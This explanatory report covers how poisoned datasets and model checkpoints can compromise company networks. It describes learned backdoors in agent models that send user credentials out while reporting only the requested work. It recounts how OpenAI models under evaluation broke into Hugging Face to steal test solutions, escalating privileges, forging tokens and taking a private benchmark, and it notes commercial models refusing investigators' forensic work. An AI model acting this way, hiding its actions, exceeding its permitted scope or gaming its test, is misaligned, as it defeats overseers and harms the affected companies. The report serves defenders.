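# How poisoned datasets and models can open company networks, and how to reduce the risk

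## How a dataset or model can open a company network

A language model produces text by processing its input with a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training on many examples. Training a model from scratch costs more than most companies can spend, so many start with one that someone else has published. They download a checkpoint, which is a saved file of a model's weights, sometimes accompanied by code or settings, from a model hub such as Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can publish models and datasets. They then train the model further on their own data, using their own machines or a rented account, which is called private fine-tuning.

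"Private" describes the company's data and machines, but the starting model still comes from strangers, and often so does part of the training data. This material can carry code that runs on the machine opening it, which is called load-time code execution. It can also give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until an attacker's signal, the trigger, appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction. It classes tampering with a model's code as a familiar kind of malware. Tampering with the weights produces a learned backdoor, where the model has picked up a conditional rule in training and the file contains no malicious code.

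### From download to help desk

A hypothetical pump manufacturer with 600 staff wants an assistant for its help desk. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) divides building such a system into choosing a base model, collecting data and fine-tuning. The manufacturer adds a fourth step when it connects the assistant to its internal systems.

An engineer downloads a popular model checkpoint and a public dataset of help-desk conversations to her workstation, then opens both with a standard software library to see whether they are any good. She has seen a download counter and some benchmark scores, but she has no provenance for either, meaning a checkable record of where the files came from and who changed them.

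Next she copies the files to a rented server and mixes the public conversations with 30,000 of the company's old tickets. Fine-tuning processes the mixture in small batches. The software compares the model's answer with the answer in the example and shifts the weights slightly to make the example's answer more likely. It does this for good and bad examples alike, so an attacker can poison the data by adding harmful examples that teach the model what the attacker wants. Harmful examples can also come from sources other than public datasets. Developers increasingly let a stronger "teacher" model carry out tasks and train a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues showed that a hostile web page can steer the teacher into a harmful action, which then enters the training data even though no outsider touched the dataset.

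Finally the company turns the model into an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a shell, email or an internal database. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps track of its work over many turns and carries out plans of several steps. The pump maker's agent reads incoming tickets, searches shared folders and resets staff passwords. Each machine along the way holds different credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens):

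| Stage and machine | What comes from strangers | Credentials on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection, on the engineer's workstation | Checkpoint with its settings and code; public dataset with its loading script | Her keys to the model hub, the company's source code and its cloud account |
| Fine-tuning, on the rented server | The same files; any recordings of a teacher model on outside websites | Keys to the ticket archive and to the store of finished models |
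| Daily use, on the assistant's server | Emails, tickets and attachments from customers and suppliers | Service accounts for tickets, shared folders and the staff directory |

The model does not learn from the emails in the last row, because training has ended, but they can deliver a trigger. The table omits adapters because the pump maker did not use any. An adapter is a small add-on file of weights that changes a larger model's behaviour. Developers often share adapters, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists poisoned ones among the entry points for an attack. A company that refuses unknown checkpoints but accepts unknown adapters is still exposed.

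### Code that runs when a file opens

Load-time code execution happens within moments of the engineer opening the file, and it requires no training or trigger. Some formats let the publisher supply a script for reading the data, which the library runs. In other cases, a flaw in the library lets an attacker run commands through a file that should contain only data. Deleting the dataset ten minutes later does not undo what the code has already done.

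The code can reach whatever the account that opened the file can reach, such as documents on the disk, keys in the program's settings, and other machines on the same network. The workstation becomes a foothold, the first machine or account in the network that an intruder controls. The intruder can then use the keys found there to spread to other machines and accounts, which is called lateral movement. This sequence has already happened at the model hub Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The security firm Elastic notes that the intruder could read secrets in the program's environment there before going on to collect cloud credentials.

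Security teams know how to look for the evidence. For example, a process that should only read data starts a shell or contacts an address that nobody in the company has used before, or someone uses a training job's key to log in elsewhere. Egress control, which limits the outside addresses a machine may contact, can stop malicious code from reaching its operator, and the blocked attempt is a warning. A malware scanner can also find the code in the downloaded files, unless the code has erased itself. Microsoft names scanning and ordinary software security as the first line of defence against such code.

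### Behaviour stored in the weights

A learned backdoor can stay inactive for months, including while an engineer inspects the checkpoint and during fine-tuning. It activates when the trigger appears after the model is deployed.

Triggers can take forms other than a secret password. Li and colleagues advise thinking of them as a class of conditions, which may include a topic, a long template or a change of language. In practice, it matters to a company how the condition is met. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, a 2026 paper on triggers made of writing style, describes an assistant that processes outside emails, support tickets and uploaded documents, so an attacker can deliver the trigger by writing to the company as any customer would. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the date on the system clock, so the attacker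 doesn't have to deliver it.

This differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A trigger doesn't have to state what the attacker wants, as an injected instruction must in some form, because the instruction is already in the model's weights. The trigger can look like innocent text or not be text at all, so a filter that searches incoming mail for suspicious commands may find none.

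A model emits text, and its weights cannot open a network connection or read a folder. A surrounding program recognises part of the text as a request to use a tool and carries out the request with the credentials of the assistant's service account. A learned backdoor can reach the network only through this mechanism, so its reach is limited to the tools and permissions that the company has granted. If the pump maker's assistant can only search tickets, no training data can enable it to reset a password. Boisvert and colleagues note that, in their own attack, the surrounding software rejects any action outside its fixed set as invalid.

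Blocking unknown outside addresses prevents one harmful action but leaves others possible. Boisvert and colleagues list changing permissions, deleting data, taking over accounts and mailing confidential material through approved connections. A model without any tools can also cause harm through people. In the attack on the email-reading assistant, the assistant inserted the attacker's web link into summaries and draft replies, where an employee might trust and click it.

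Companies nevertheless keep expanding what their agents may do, since an assistant that can only search is not very useful. In May 2026, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partner agencies from several countries warned that agents' autonomy and interconnection bring risks such as privilege escalation, in which someone gains more rights than the owner meant to give (CISA, 2026). The October 2026 theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows how useful an internal AI tool can be to an intruder. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that attackers who already controlled one employee's computer used such a tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices. Binance's statement, quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), describes the tool as compromised.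 The attackers hijacked the tool, and neither report mentions poisoning.

The evidence of a learned backdoor lies mostly in the record of tool calls, if the company keeps one. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents that did the requested job, sent the user's credentials to an outside address in the same step, and then described only the requested job. The agents had learned in training to leave out the transfer. When the researchers showed the original model the same transfer in its context, it mentioned the transfer in over 90% of its replies. An employee who reads the assistant's summaries would therefore see only correct work, and the calls would carry valid credentials from an account that makes such calls all day. The company has to check whether each call fitted the request that preceded it, which is harder than checking whether a process started a shell.

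### Three parts of reliability

An attacker wants a learned backdoor to fire when triggered, to stay silent otherwise, and to survive later training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give each of these a measure. Write $\pi$ for the model, $x$ for an ordinary input, $x_\delta$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $a^*$ for the action the attacker wants. Then

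$$\text{attack success rate} = P[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*], \qquad \text{false trigger rate} = P[\pi(x) = a^*].$$

The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the model does what the attacker wants. The false trigger rate is the share of untriggered cases in which the malicious behaviour appears. To test whether the behaviour survives further training, the researchers measure the attack success rate again after each stage.

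An attack success rate means little without the false trigger rate. A model that leaked credentials in reply to every request would have a perfect attack success rate, but somebody would probably notice it within a day. Even small false trigger rates add up. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and on at most 0.6% of the others. At a hypothetical 500 requests a day, a 0.6% rate would produce three stray calls daily, and a defender who reads the tool log would have a fair chance of seeing one within a week. Microsoft also found that incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor, so the attacker does not fully control what activates it.

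Whether a backdoor survives later training depends partly on how the poison came in. If it was in the downloaded checkpoint, the backdoor has to survive the company's own fine-tuning. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean examples cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports outcomes ranging from complete erasure to a backdoor that persists or takes a different route. If the poison was in the dataset, the company's fine-tuning installs the backdoor, which faces no later training unless somebody trains the model again. The pump maker took both files from strangers, so a single training run could weaken a backdoor in the checkpoint while installing another from the dataset.

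Success rates from different experiments are hard to compare because researchers measure success differently. Zhan and colleagues check whether the model's next step is the malicious one, while Boisvert and colleagues check whether the malicious action occurs anywhere in a whole task, which gives the backdoor more chances to activate.

### The chain of conditions

For a learned backdoor to open a network, a company has to adopt the material, the model has to learn the backdoor and keep it, the trigger has to arrive, and the agent needs permissions worth having. If any one of these fails, the attack fails, so the expected number of exposed networks is a product:

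$$N = D \times a \times r \times t \times p$$

Here $D$ is the number of downloads, and $a$ is the share that ends up in a company's fine-tuning run. Reliability, $r$, is the chance that the finished model contains the backdoor and acts on the trigger. $t$ is the chance that the trigger arrives, and $p$ is the share of these companies that connect the model to useful internal tools. Each share or chance applies only to the cases that met the earlier conditions.

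The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a poisoned dataset has 2,000 downloads, 5% of them by companies. If each company downloads it once, that makes 100 companies. Half of them use the dataset for fine-tuning, and a tenth of those 50 connect the model to internal tools, which leaves 5. If the trigger always reaches the model and works 97% of the time, about 4.9 networks are exposed on average. If it works 10% of the time, the average is 0.5.

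An attacker may need to get into only one network. If five connected companies each have a 10% chance of being breached, the expected number of exposed networks is 0.5, but the chance that at least one is exposed is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. If the attacker sends each company's help desk ten triggering emails instead of one, and each email has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance of getting into any given company rises to 65% and the expected number of exposed networks to about 3.3. Assuming independence favors the attacker, since a model that ignores the trigger in one ticket may well ignore it in similar tickets. Ten odd emails also leave more of a trail than one. Still, a low success rate per attempt protects a company much less when outsiders can write to its assistant as often as they like.

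The company has the most control over $p$ because it decides which accounts the assistant may use. It cannot know whether a stranger poisoned the data, and it can only partly test whether the model learned anything from poisoned data. Setting $p$ to zero for password resets removes that path regardless of the other factors.

The same control does not protect against load-time code execution, which takes fewer steps. All 100 companies that downloaded the dataset may open it, including the 50 that never train on it and the 45 that train a model but don't connect it to anything. If the hidden code runs at one in ten of the 100 companies, the attacker gains a foothold in ten networks before anyone has built an assistant.

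## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code at Hugging Face and, within a day, gained control of several internal clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. The intruder was a group of OpenAI models being evaluated for their hacking skills, and they apparently broke in to steal the solutions to the test. Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a much longer technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI has since published its own technical report.

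Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, dated 9 to 13 July. The total reflects the agents' persistence more than the damage they did, because it includes preparation on other companies' machines and most of the actions failed. Delinea, a company that sells access-control software, estimates in *Every credential was a read* (2026) that the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Its analysis of the timeline counts only 271 actions in the phases that reached the internal network. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total, took place on Saturday 11 July, when the agents got in.

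### A data file that returned the worker's secrets

Hugging Face's website can show the first rows of an uploaded dataset. To produce this preview, a program called a worker reads the dataset's configuration, opens the files listed there and returns some of their contents. Anyone who uploads a dataset therefore influences which files a production machine opens. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the timeline's summary, which traces both of the agents' entry points to this loading process.

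The agents first tried to make the worker fetch data from network addresses. One was the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine gets its own credentials. The loading software checked each address against a list of permitted ones and rejected them all.

The agents then turned to HDF5, a file format for large scientific datasets. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in another file, which the software reading it will then open. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* points out that this feature has been a documented part of the format since version 1.0.0. On 11 July the agents published a dataset whose valid HDF5 files referred to files on the worker itself. The worker opened those files with its own permissions, and the service returned their contents as if they were rows of data.

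Delinea lists three files that the agents obtained this way. One held the worker's environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. These included keys to Hugging Face's Amazon cloud account and a database password with no expiry date. The other two files contained the worker's source code, which showed the agents how the loader turned a configuration into actions.

The check on remote addresses covered only what the worker fetched over the network, so it did not apply when the worker opened a file on its own machine instead. The service then sent the secrets out in its ordinary reply to a preview request, without using an unusual connection. Preventing this requires a separate limit on which local files the loader may open.

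The 16 July disclosure described both entry points as ways of running code, the first through a dataset loader that accepted remote code. The timeline corrects this account, showing that no attacker code ran during the HDF5 read. Defenders therefore could not have detected the read by scanning the dataset for malicious code or by monitoring for the worker starting a shell. The read exposed production credentials without load-time code execution or a learned backdoor.

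The format's maintainers deny that HDF5 was at fault. In *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*, Heber (2026) writes that the feature worked as documented and that Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own processing software. But he accepts that a feature that is useful among colleagues becomes dangerous when strangers supply the files. He advises giving the reading program as few file permissions as possible and refusing outside references unless the job requires them. He would apply the same caution to HDF5's other ways of loading outside material, such as links and plugins. The HDF Group now wants a mode for untrusted files that denies such access by default.

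### Code on the workers

The second entry point did run code. Hugging Face's loader passed part of the dataset's description through Jinja2, a template engine that fills in blanks in a text by evaluating short expressions, as when a mailing system inserts each customer's name. The loader didn't restrict what these expressions could do, so an attacker could write one that ran commands on the worker with the worker's permissions.

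OpenAI reports that one agent first confirmed, without running a command, that one could run this way, and that an agent ran one soon afterwards. The agents eventually ran code on 41 dataset workers. They installed a small control script that checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. They also used ordinary public services such as text-sharing sites.

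This complicates egress control because a company that fine-tunes public models usually has to let its machines contact a model hub. A rule that always allows this contact would also allow a control channel hidden in the hub's datasets. Allowing downloads but not uploads would at least have kept the script from returning its results to the hub.

### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its services with Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across many machines. Each program runs in a pod, a compartment meant to isolate it from other programs. Each machine is called a node, and a group of nodes is called a cluster. An intruder in a pod controls one program, but gaining full ("root") rights on the node would give them control of everything on that machine.

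By 10:10 UTC on 11 July the agents were reading the identity token that Kubernetes places in every pod by default. The loader's address check had kept them from reaching the metadata service, but their own code was now running inside the pod and could contact it directly. The service gave them the node's cloud credentials, which they used to authenticate to the cluster as the node and request new tokens for the cluster's storage drivers, the programs that attach disks to pods. The cluster issued tokens valid for 24 hours.

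The storage drivers had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and Hugging Face had no rule that rejected pods with dangerous privileges. By 19:53 the agents had created a pod with the node's disk attached, which gave them root on the node. Six minutes later they logged in to an internal database with the password from the HDF5 read. Hugging Face's logs show that they read from the database without changing it, and contain no sign of bulk extraction.

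Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agents read the cluster's stored secrets, including one entry that contained 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote of that read, "Everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it." With a key to the company's private network, the agents enrolled outside machines 181 times as if they were the company's own.

Another of the 136 keys belonged to a connector, an internal service through which staff and programs reached the clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector a single credential with administrator rights on all of them. At 22:43 the agents used it and became administrators of two clusters within a second. Delinea, working from the timeline, says they reached most of the other clusters the same way. OpenAI's summary lists only administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. The difference is unresolved, but both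 accounts describe a spread across several clusters, which OpenAI says took under 13 hours from the first code in a single pod.

The agents also took a signing key that let them forge valid identity tokens instead of stealing them. Delinea wrote that the agents had been seen using the forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI's report describes a more serious case, in which an agent used a forged token to download a private 731 MB benchmark file from a user's account.

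Delinea divides the escalation into twelve steps and classes ten of them as reading a credential that was already there. Delinea sells credential management, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize credentials, but the sequence mostly supports its account. After exploiting the two loader flaws, the agents advanced mainly by using valid credentials, which gave login checks little reason to block them. However, keys issued to a node in Hugging Face's cloud account were later used from external hosting providers, and no system rejected them because of the unusual location.

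Other permissions were tight enough to limit the intrusion, even though no one noticed it in time. The node's role did not allow the agents to change anything in the cloud account, and Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys. The agents also could not reach the main database behind the public site from the machines they controlled.

The intruder's goal also limited the damage. The agents ran their destructive cloud commands in a test mode, which checks whether a command would succeed but does not carry it out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal with the same administrator rights would probably have done more damage.

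### What the agents reached

The first disclosure said only that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, and that a review of customer data was still under way. According to the timeline, the review found that the agents had accessed the contents of five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with the hacking test. The only customer records they accessed were technical data about search queries.

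The figure of five datasets covers only customer content. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of bulk extraction in the logs does not mean that no data was taken.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications. Its published packages match their expected digests, short fingerprints that change if a file changes. But the agents did have write access to some internal source code, which the first disclosure omitted when it said the software supply chain was clean. On 13 July they altered a private repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change. This caused an automated build system to run a small program that contacted an outside address. The proposal was closed without a merge, and no altered software reached users.

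Most of this evidence comes from Hugging Face and OpenAI themselves, but a little comes from outside researchers. They found two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen files, and recovered 510 of the 544 objects in them, according to their sponsored article in SC Media, *Dead drops in public*. The uploads span less than nine hours, from the afternoon of 11 July to early on 12 July, so they can confirm part of the escalation but not the full extent of the intrusion.

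### Detection and repairs

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face presented detection as a success, saying that a language model had sorted security alerts and that the connections between them had exposed the break-in. According to the timeline, the system recognised the attack but failed to rate the alert as critical, so it did not summon the on-call team. This delayed the response while the agents were spreading. Responders eventually identified the dataset-processing service as the way in and cut off access. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July.

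The investigators then had to identify which credentials the agents had taken. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack commands because their safety filters did not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines. The agents had compressed and scrambled their traffic, and a first automated scan found only about a quarter of the credentials the investigators later recovered by unscrambling it. A company that replaced only the credentials found by such a scan would have left most of the stolen ones working.

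The fixes below come from Hugging Face's two publications, with details from Heber and Delinea. Some would have blocked a step of the intrusion, while others only limit what an intruder can do afterwards.

| What Hugging Face did | Step it would have blocked |
|---|---|
| Changed how the loader handles HDF5 references to outside files | The read of the worker's secrets and source code |
| Closed the template flaw | Code execution on the workers |
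| Moved more programs from stored keys to identities issued by the platform | Later use of some long-lived keys from the worker's environment |
| Cut off all pods from the metadata service | Theft of the node's credentials, and so posing as the node |
| Tightened the rules on which pods a cluster accepts | Creation of the privileged pod that gave root on a node |
| Shut down the shared connector and began rebuilding it | Administrator access to several clusters with one credential |
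| Began restricting where credentials work from and flagging use from unexpected places | Enrolment of outside machines in the private network; use of node credentials from outside |
| Replaced all infrastructure credentials, including the signing key | No earlier step; it ends the use of stolen keys and forged tokens |
| Rebuilt the compromised nodes and, as a precaution, one core cluster | No earlier step; it removes anything the agents left behind |
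| Changed alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day | Some of the weekend's spread, though not the entry |

Closing the two loader flaws would have stopped this intrusion at the start, but only the repairs further down the table protect against a third flaw that nobody has found yet. Delinea considers blocking metadata access the most valuable of these, because it requires only a change of settings and keeps a compromised pod away from the node's credentials. The shared connector was arguably as important, because without it an intruder with root on one node would have needed another way into each of the other clusters. The intruder might still have found one among the 136 keys.

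Replacing the credentials was probably the most laborious repair, and Hugging Face did it even on clusters that the agents had never accessed. Delinea argues that this was reasonable, because when long-lived keys are shared between systems, no one can prove which ones an intruder could not have used. If each key had expired within minutes and opened only one system, the clean-up would have been much smaller.

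### What carries over to other companies

The worker needed to read datasets, and it held a database password and cloud keys as it read them. The engineer at the pump manufacturer faces much the same risk when she opens a download, because her workstation also holds keys. Public libraries that load models and datasets can have similar flaws, so a company can be exposed even if it has never used Hugging Face's internal software. Opening the files on an isolated machine without keys would leave an attacker little to steal.

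For a company that opens downloads internally, code execution is the more dangerous of the two loader flaws. Hugging Face's service sent the contents of the opened files back to the agents. On the engineer's workstation, an HDF5 file of the same kind would copy her secrets into her own table of data, where the stranger could not see them. With this flaw, they would get out only if the company later shared the table or a model trained on it repeated them. Code running on her workstation, however, can try to open a connection itself. Delinea calls the file read the more instructive flaw, which is fair for a public service.

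Some companies may not realize how similar their position is to Hugging Face's. For example, an insurer that automatically processes spreadsheets uploaded by customers and displays the results is also opening strangers' files on a production machine and returning the output.

Unlike Hugging Face, most companies that fine-tune models choose what to open. A hub accepts uploads from anyone and processes them automatically, so the agents could upload a dataset, look at the result and try again. When the address check blocked their remote requests, they found out and changed their method. Someone who plants a dataset for the pump manufacturer has to wait for an employee to download it, and usually sees no error message if the attack fails. But the same planted file can reach thousands of companies.

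Choosing datasets by a respected publisher's name offers limited protection, because anyone who has the publisher's credentials may be able to upload a dataset under that name. OpenAI reports that an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that their accounts had write access to the platform.

The break-in suggests a way to distribute a backdoored model. An intruder who can publish from other people's accounts could replace a checkpoint that companies already trust, and the companies would download the new version as a routine update. The agents did not backdoor any model, so the break-in is not evidence that learned backdoors work. Hugging Face found no replaced checkpoints in July. A company that had recorded the digests of its downloads before 9 July could have checked its own models without relying on that finding.

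## Flaws in the software that loads models and datasets

The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited the company's own processing software, which other companies don't run. Engineers elsewhere are more likely to open downloads with Hugging Face's public Python libraries: Transformers for language models, Diffusers for models that generate images, video and audio, and Datasets for training data. In 2026 researchers found flaws in Transformers and Diffusers that let a model repository (the folder holding a model's files on the hub) run code on a user's machine even when the user had refused to allow it.

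### Why opening a file can run code

Loading a saved model means rebuilding its objects in memory, such as layers, weights and settings. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so the instructions may include function calls, and pickle itself does not limit which functions a file may call. An attacker can therefore make a pickle file that runs a command while it loads, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

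Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, sorted 15 model formats by whether an author can hide code in them. These are most of them:

| Format | What a file can hold | Can loading it run the author's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle and its relatives, such as joblib and dill | Almost any Python object, with function calls | Yes |
| TensorFlow's own formats; Keras models saved as HDF5 | Weights, plus operations or layers that the author defined | Sometimes |
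| GGUF, ONNX | Weights, plus a model description limited to predefined operations | No known way |
| Safetensors, MsgPack, JSON | Numbers, text and simple structures | No known way |

Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets an author write a layer in Python, and an HDF5 file can contain that code. HDF5 was also involved in the July break-in, but for a different reason.

Hugging Face introduced Safetensors in 2022 to store weights as plain numbers. Adoption has been slow. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) report that 6.6% of models use it, and they attribute the slow adoption mostly to worries about compatibility. For datasets, tables in formats such as CSV and Parquet serve the same purpose. Hugging Face's *Build and load* explains that the Datasets library recognises such files by their extension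 and reads them with its own code, so the publisher doesn't have to supply any.

A safe weights format protects only the weights file, but a repository usually contains several others. Chat models usually include a template that formats conversations as the model saw them in training. The library fills in the template with Jinja2, the engine that the agents exploited on Hugging Face's workers, so a hostile template is dangerous unless the loading software restricts the engine. Even with those restrictions, a template can add words to every conversation. A survey cited by Siddiq and colleagues lists prompt templates among the places where an attacker can interfere.

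### Code that publishers include openly

The Transformers library can build a standard model from a short settings file, config.json, because it already contains the code for that architecture. A new architecture, such as one that represents word order differently, needs new code. The weights are useless without that code, so the research group publishes Python files along with them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, came with such files, which the library imports and runs while loading the model.

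Datasets had an equivalent called a loading script. According to Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script*, publishers wrote one when their data came in an unsupported format or needed complicated preparation. The script could also download files from any website.

Hugging Face introduced a setting called trust_remote_code for both kinds of code, and it is off by default. If a repository needs custom code, loading stops with an error that links to the code and asks the user to turn the setting on if she accepts the code.

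The setting is only a consent check. It does not inspect or isolate the code, and it relies on the user to read what she is agreeing to. Unless she also pins a revision (names one exact version of the repository), her consent applies to whatever the publisher has put there by the time she loads it.

### CVE-2026-4372, a way around the refusal

Some companies forbid their engineers to turn on trust_remote_code. For about six months, that rule could fail to protect them, because a flaw (CVE-2026-4372) let a model run code through Transformers without any warning, even with the setting off.

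Pluto Security, which found the flaw, explains the mechanism in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. When Transformers read a downloaded config.json, it copied nearly every entry into its own settings, including entries that only the library was supposed to set. One of these internal settings determined which routine computed attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of its input to each other. The library could download fast versions of such routines, called kernels, from the hub. If the setting named a repository, the library downloaded the Python package stored there and imported it, which ran the package's code.

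The library's consent check covered custom model code but not kernels, so users saw no prompt. The format of the weights made no difference. A JSON file cannot contain a program that runs by itself, but it can contain the address of one. This makes JSON, which Zhao and colleagues class as safe, dangerous if the software reading the file fetches whatever is at that address.

The developers had partly foreseen this. Transformers overrode the public version of the setting when it read a configuration and deleted the internal version when it saved one. But it did not delete the internal version when reading a configuration, which is when a stranger's file is loaded.

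Pluto says the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only on machines that also have the optional kernels package. The public advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 and doesn't mention the package. Pluto's narrower range is probably right, since the firm traced the vulnerable code to a change made in 4.56.0. In either case, the remedy is to install 5.3.0 or later.

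The dates matter for anyone checking old machines:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Version 4.56.0 introduces the flaw |
| 23 February 2026 | Pluto reports it through a bug-bounty site, whose automated system wrongly closes the report as a duplicate |
| 4 March 2026 | Version 5.3.0 fixes it |
| 24 May 2026 | The public vulnerability record appears, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10 (Pluto had proposed 9.6) |

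Hugging Face fixed the flaw quickly, within ten days of the report, but defenders waited another 81 days for an advisory. Until then, the only public notice was a line in the release notes about kernel fixes "including a security vulnerability", with no severity and no mention of trust_remote_code. Holding back details can give users time to update before attackers learn of a flaw, but it helped less than usual here because anyone watching the project could work out the flaw from the corrected code, which was public. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

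Pluto counts 232 million downloads of affected versions during the exposure period. That figure overstates the danger, because only machines with the kernels package were vulnerable, and that package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Neither number is a count of machines, since automated build systems download the same packages repeatedly. Pluto argues that the kernels requirement concentrated the risk without reducing it, because the package is most common on GPU servers that hold cloud keys and training data. It seems fairer to say that far fewer machines were exposed, but that those machines were unusually attractive to attackers. Pluto demonstrated the flaw itself and describes no real attack that used it.

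The fix made Transformers ignore the dangerous internal settings in downloaded files. It also extended the consent check to any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted settings to a list of forbidden ones, which is complete only if the developers have thought of every dangerous setting.

Other flaws in the same library support that concern. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026) describes one in version 5.2.0. The loader for one type of model took the value of trust_remote_code from the model's own configuration file, so the publisher could overrule the user. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a milder flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. One loading function saved a stranger's Python file to disk before asking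 for consent, and left it there if the user declined. The library did not run the file then, but CERT/CC warns that the file might run later, during a load the user trusts. There was no patch when CERT/CC published its note on 1 September, so a company that had upgraded to 5.3.0 because of Pluto's finding could still have this flaw.

The pattern extends beyond Hugging Face. PyTorch, the library underneath most of these models, has a restricted mode for opening pickle files that is supposed to load only weights. Pluto points to CVE-2025-32434, a flaw disclosed in April 2025 that allowed a crafted file to run code even in that mode.

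### Diffusers checked in one place and loaded code in another

Diffusers uses the same consent setting. Diffusers first downloaded a repository's files and then built the model from them. Zaban and Shani (2026) found in *FaceHugger* that the library checked for custom code only during the download, although the code ran while the model was being built. The check itself was sound, but anything that skipped the download or made the two steps use different files bypassed it.

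This could happen in several ways. If a user combined a model from one repository with custom code from another, the check looked through the wrong repository's file list (OSV, *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v*, 2026). In another case (CVE-2026-44827), the building step treated a certain file as custom code, but the check did not.

CVE-2026-45804 was a timing flaw. The library fetched the configuration and checked it, then fetched everything else in a separate request. A publisher who changed the repository between the two requests could add code that had never been checked. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, and the attack worked only on a first or forced download, so it would have almost no chance against one chosen company. But the publisher of a popular repository could make the change briefly, undo it, and repeat until the change happened to land between the two requests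 of some downloads.

The variant involving local copies should worry careful companies most. If a user loaded a model from a folder on her own disk, old versions of Diffusers had nothing to download, so they never reached the consent check. A company might well copy a model into its own storage and have everyone load it from there to avoid depending on the hub, thereby bypassing the consent check. OSV advises anyone who cannot upgrade to look through such copies for unexpected Python files before loading them.

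Version 0.38.0, released around the end of April 2026, moved the check to the one function that loads every custom module, wherever it comes from. Zaban and Shani published their analysis on 27 July. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports more than 8.1 million downloads of the library that month.

Zaban and Shani also found a related timing flaw in Transformers that affects users who have agreed to run custom code. Some loading routes fetched the newest version of that code, even if the publisher had changed it since the check. The library printed a warning but still ran the code. Users can avoid this by pinning the code to an exact revision, but not simply by trusting a well-known publisher.

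### How common malicious code and custom code are

The best-known count of malicious repositories dates from 2024, when the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group ran a detector called MalHug on an internal mirror of Hugging Face for over three months. MalHug, which Zhao and colleagues built, monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets and found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset loading scripts. Some gave the attacker remote control of the machine, while others stole browser credentials or collected information about the system.

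That is about one model in 7,700 and one dataset in 19,600. A company that opened 200 models at random would have had a 2.5% chance of getting at least one of the 91. Companies don't choose at random, and attackers try to get their repositories noticed, so the real chance could be higher or lower. MalHug looked only at loading scripts, pickle-type files and custom Keras layers, so it would not have examined a configuration file like the one in CVE-2026-4372.

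Siddiq and colleagues measured something different, namely how many repositories include custom loading code at all, whether harmful or not. They covered five platforms and recorded the safeguards each one had in October 2025:

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | Automated scans of uploads; warnings |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | Community guidelines |
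| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | A warning after download |
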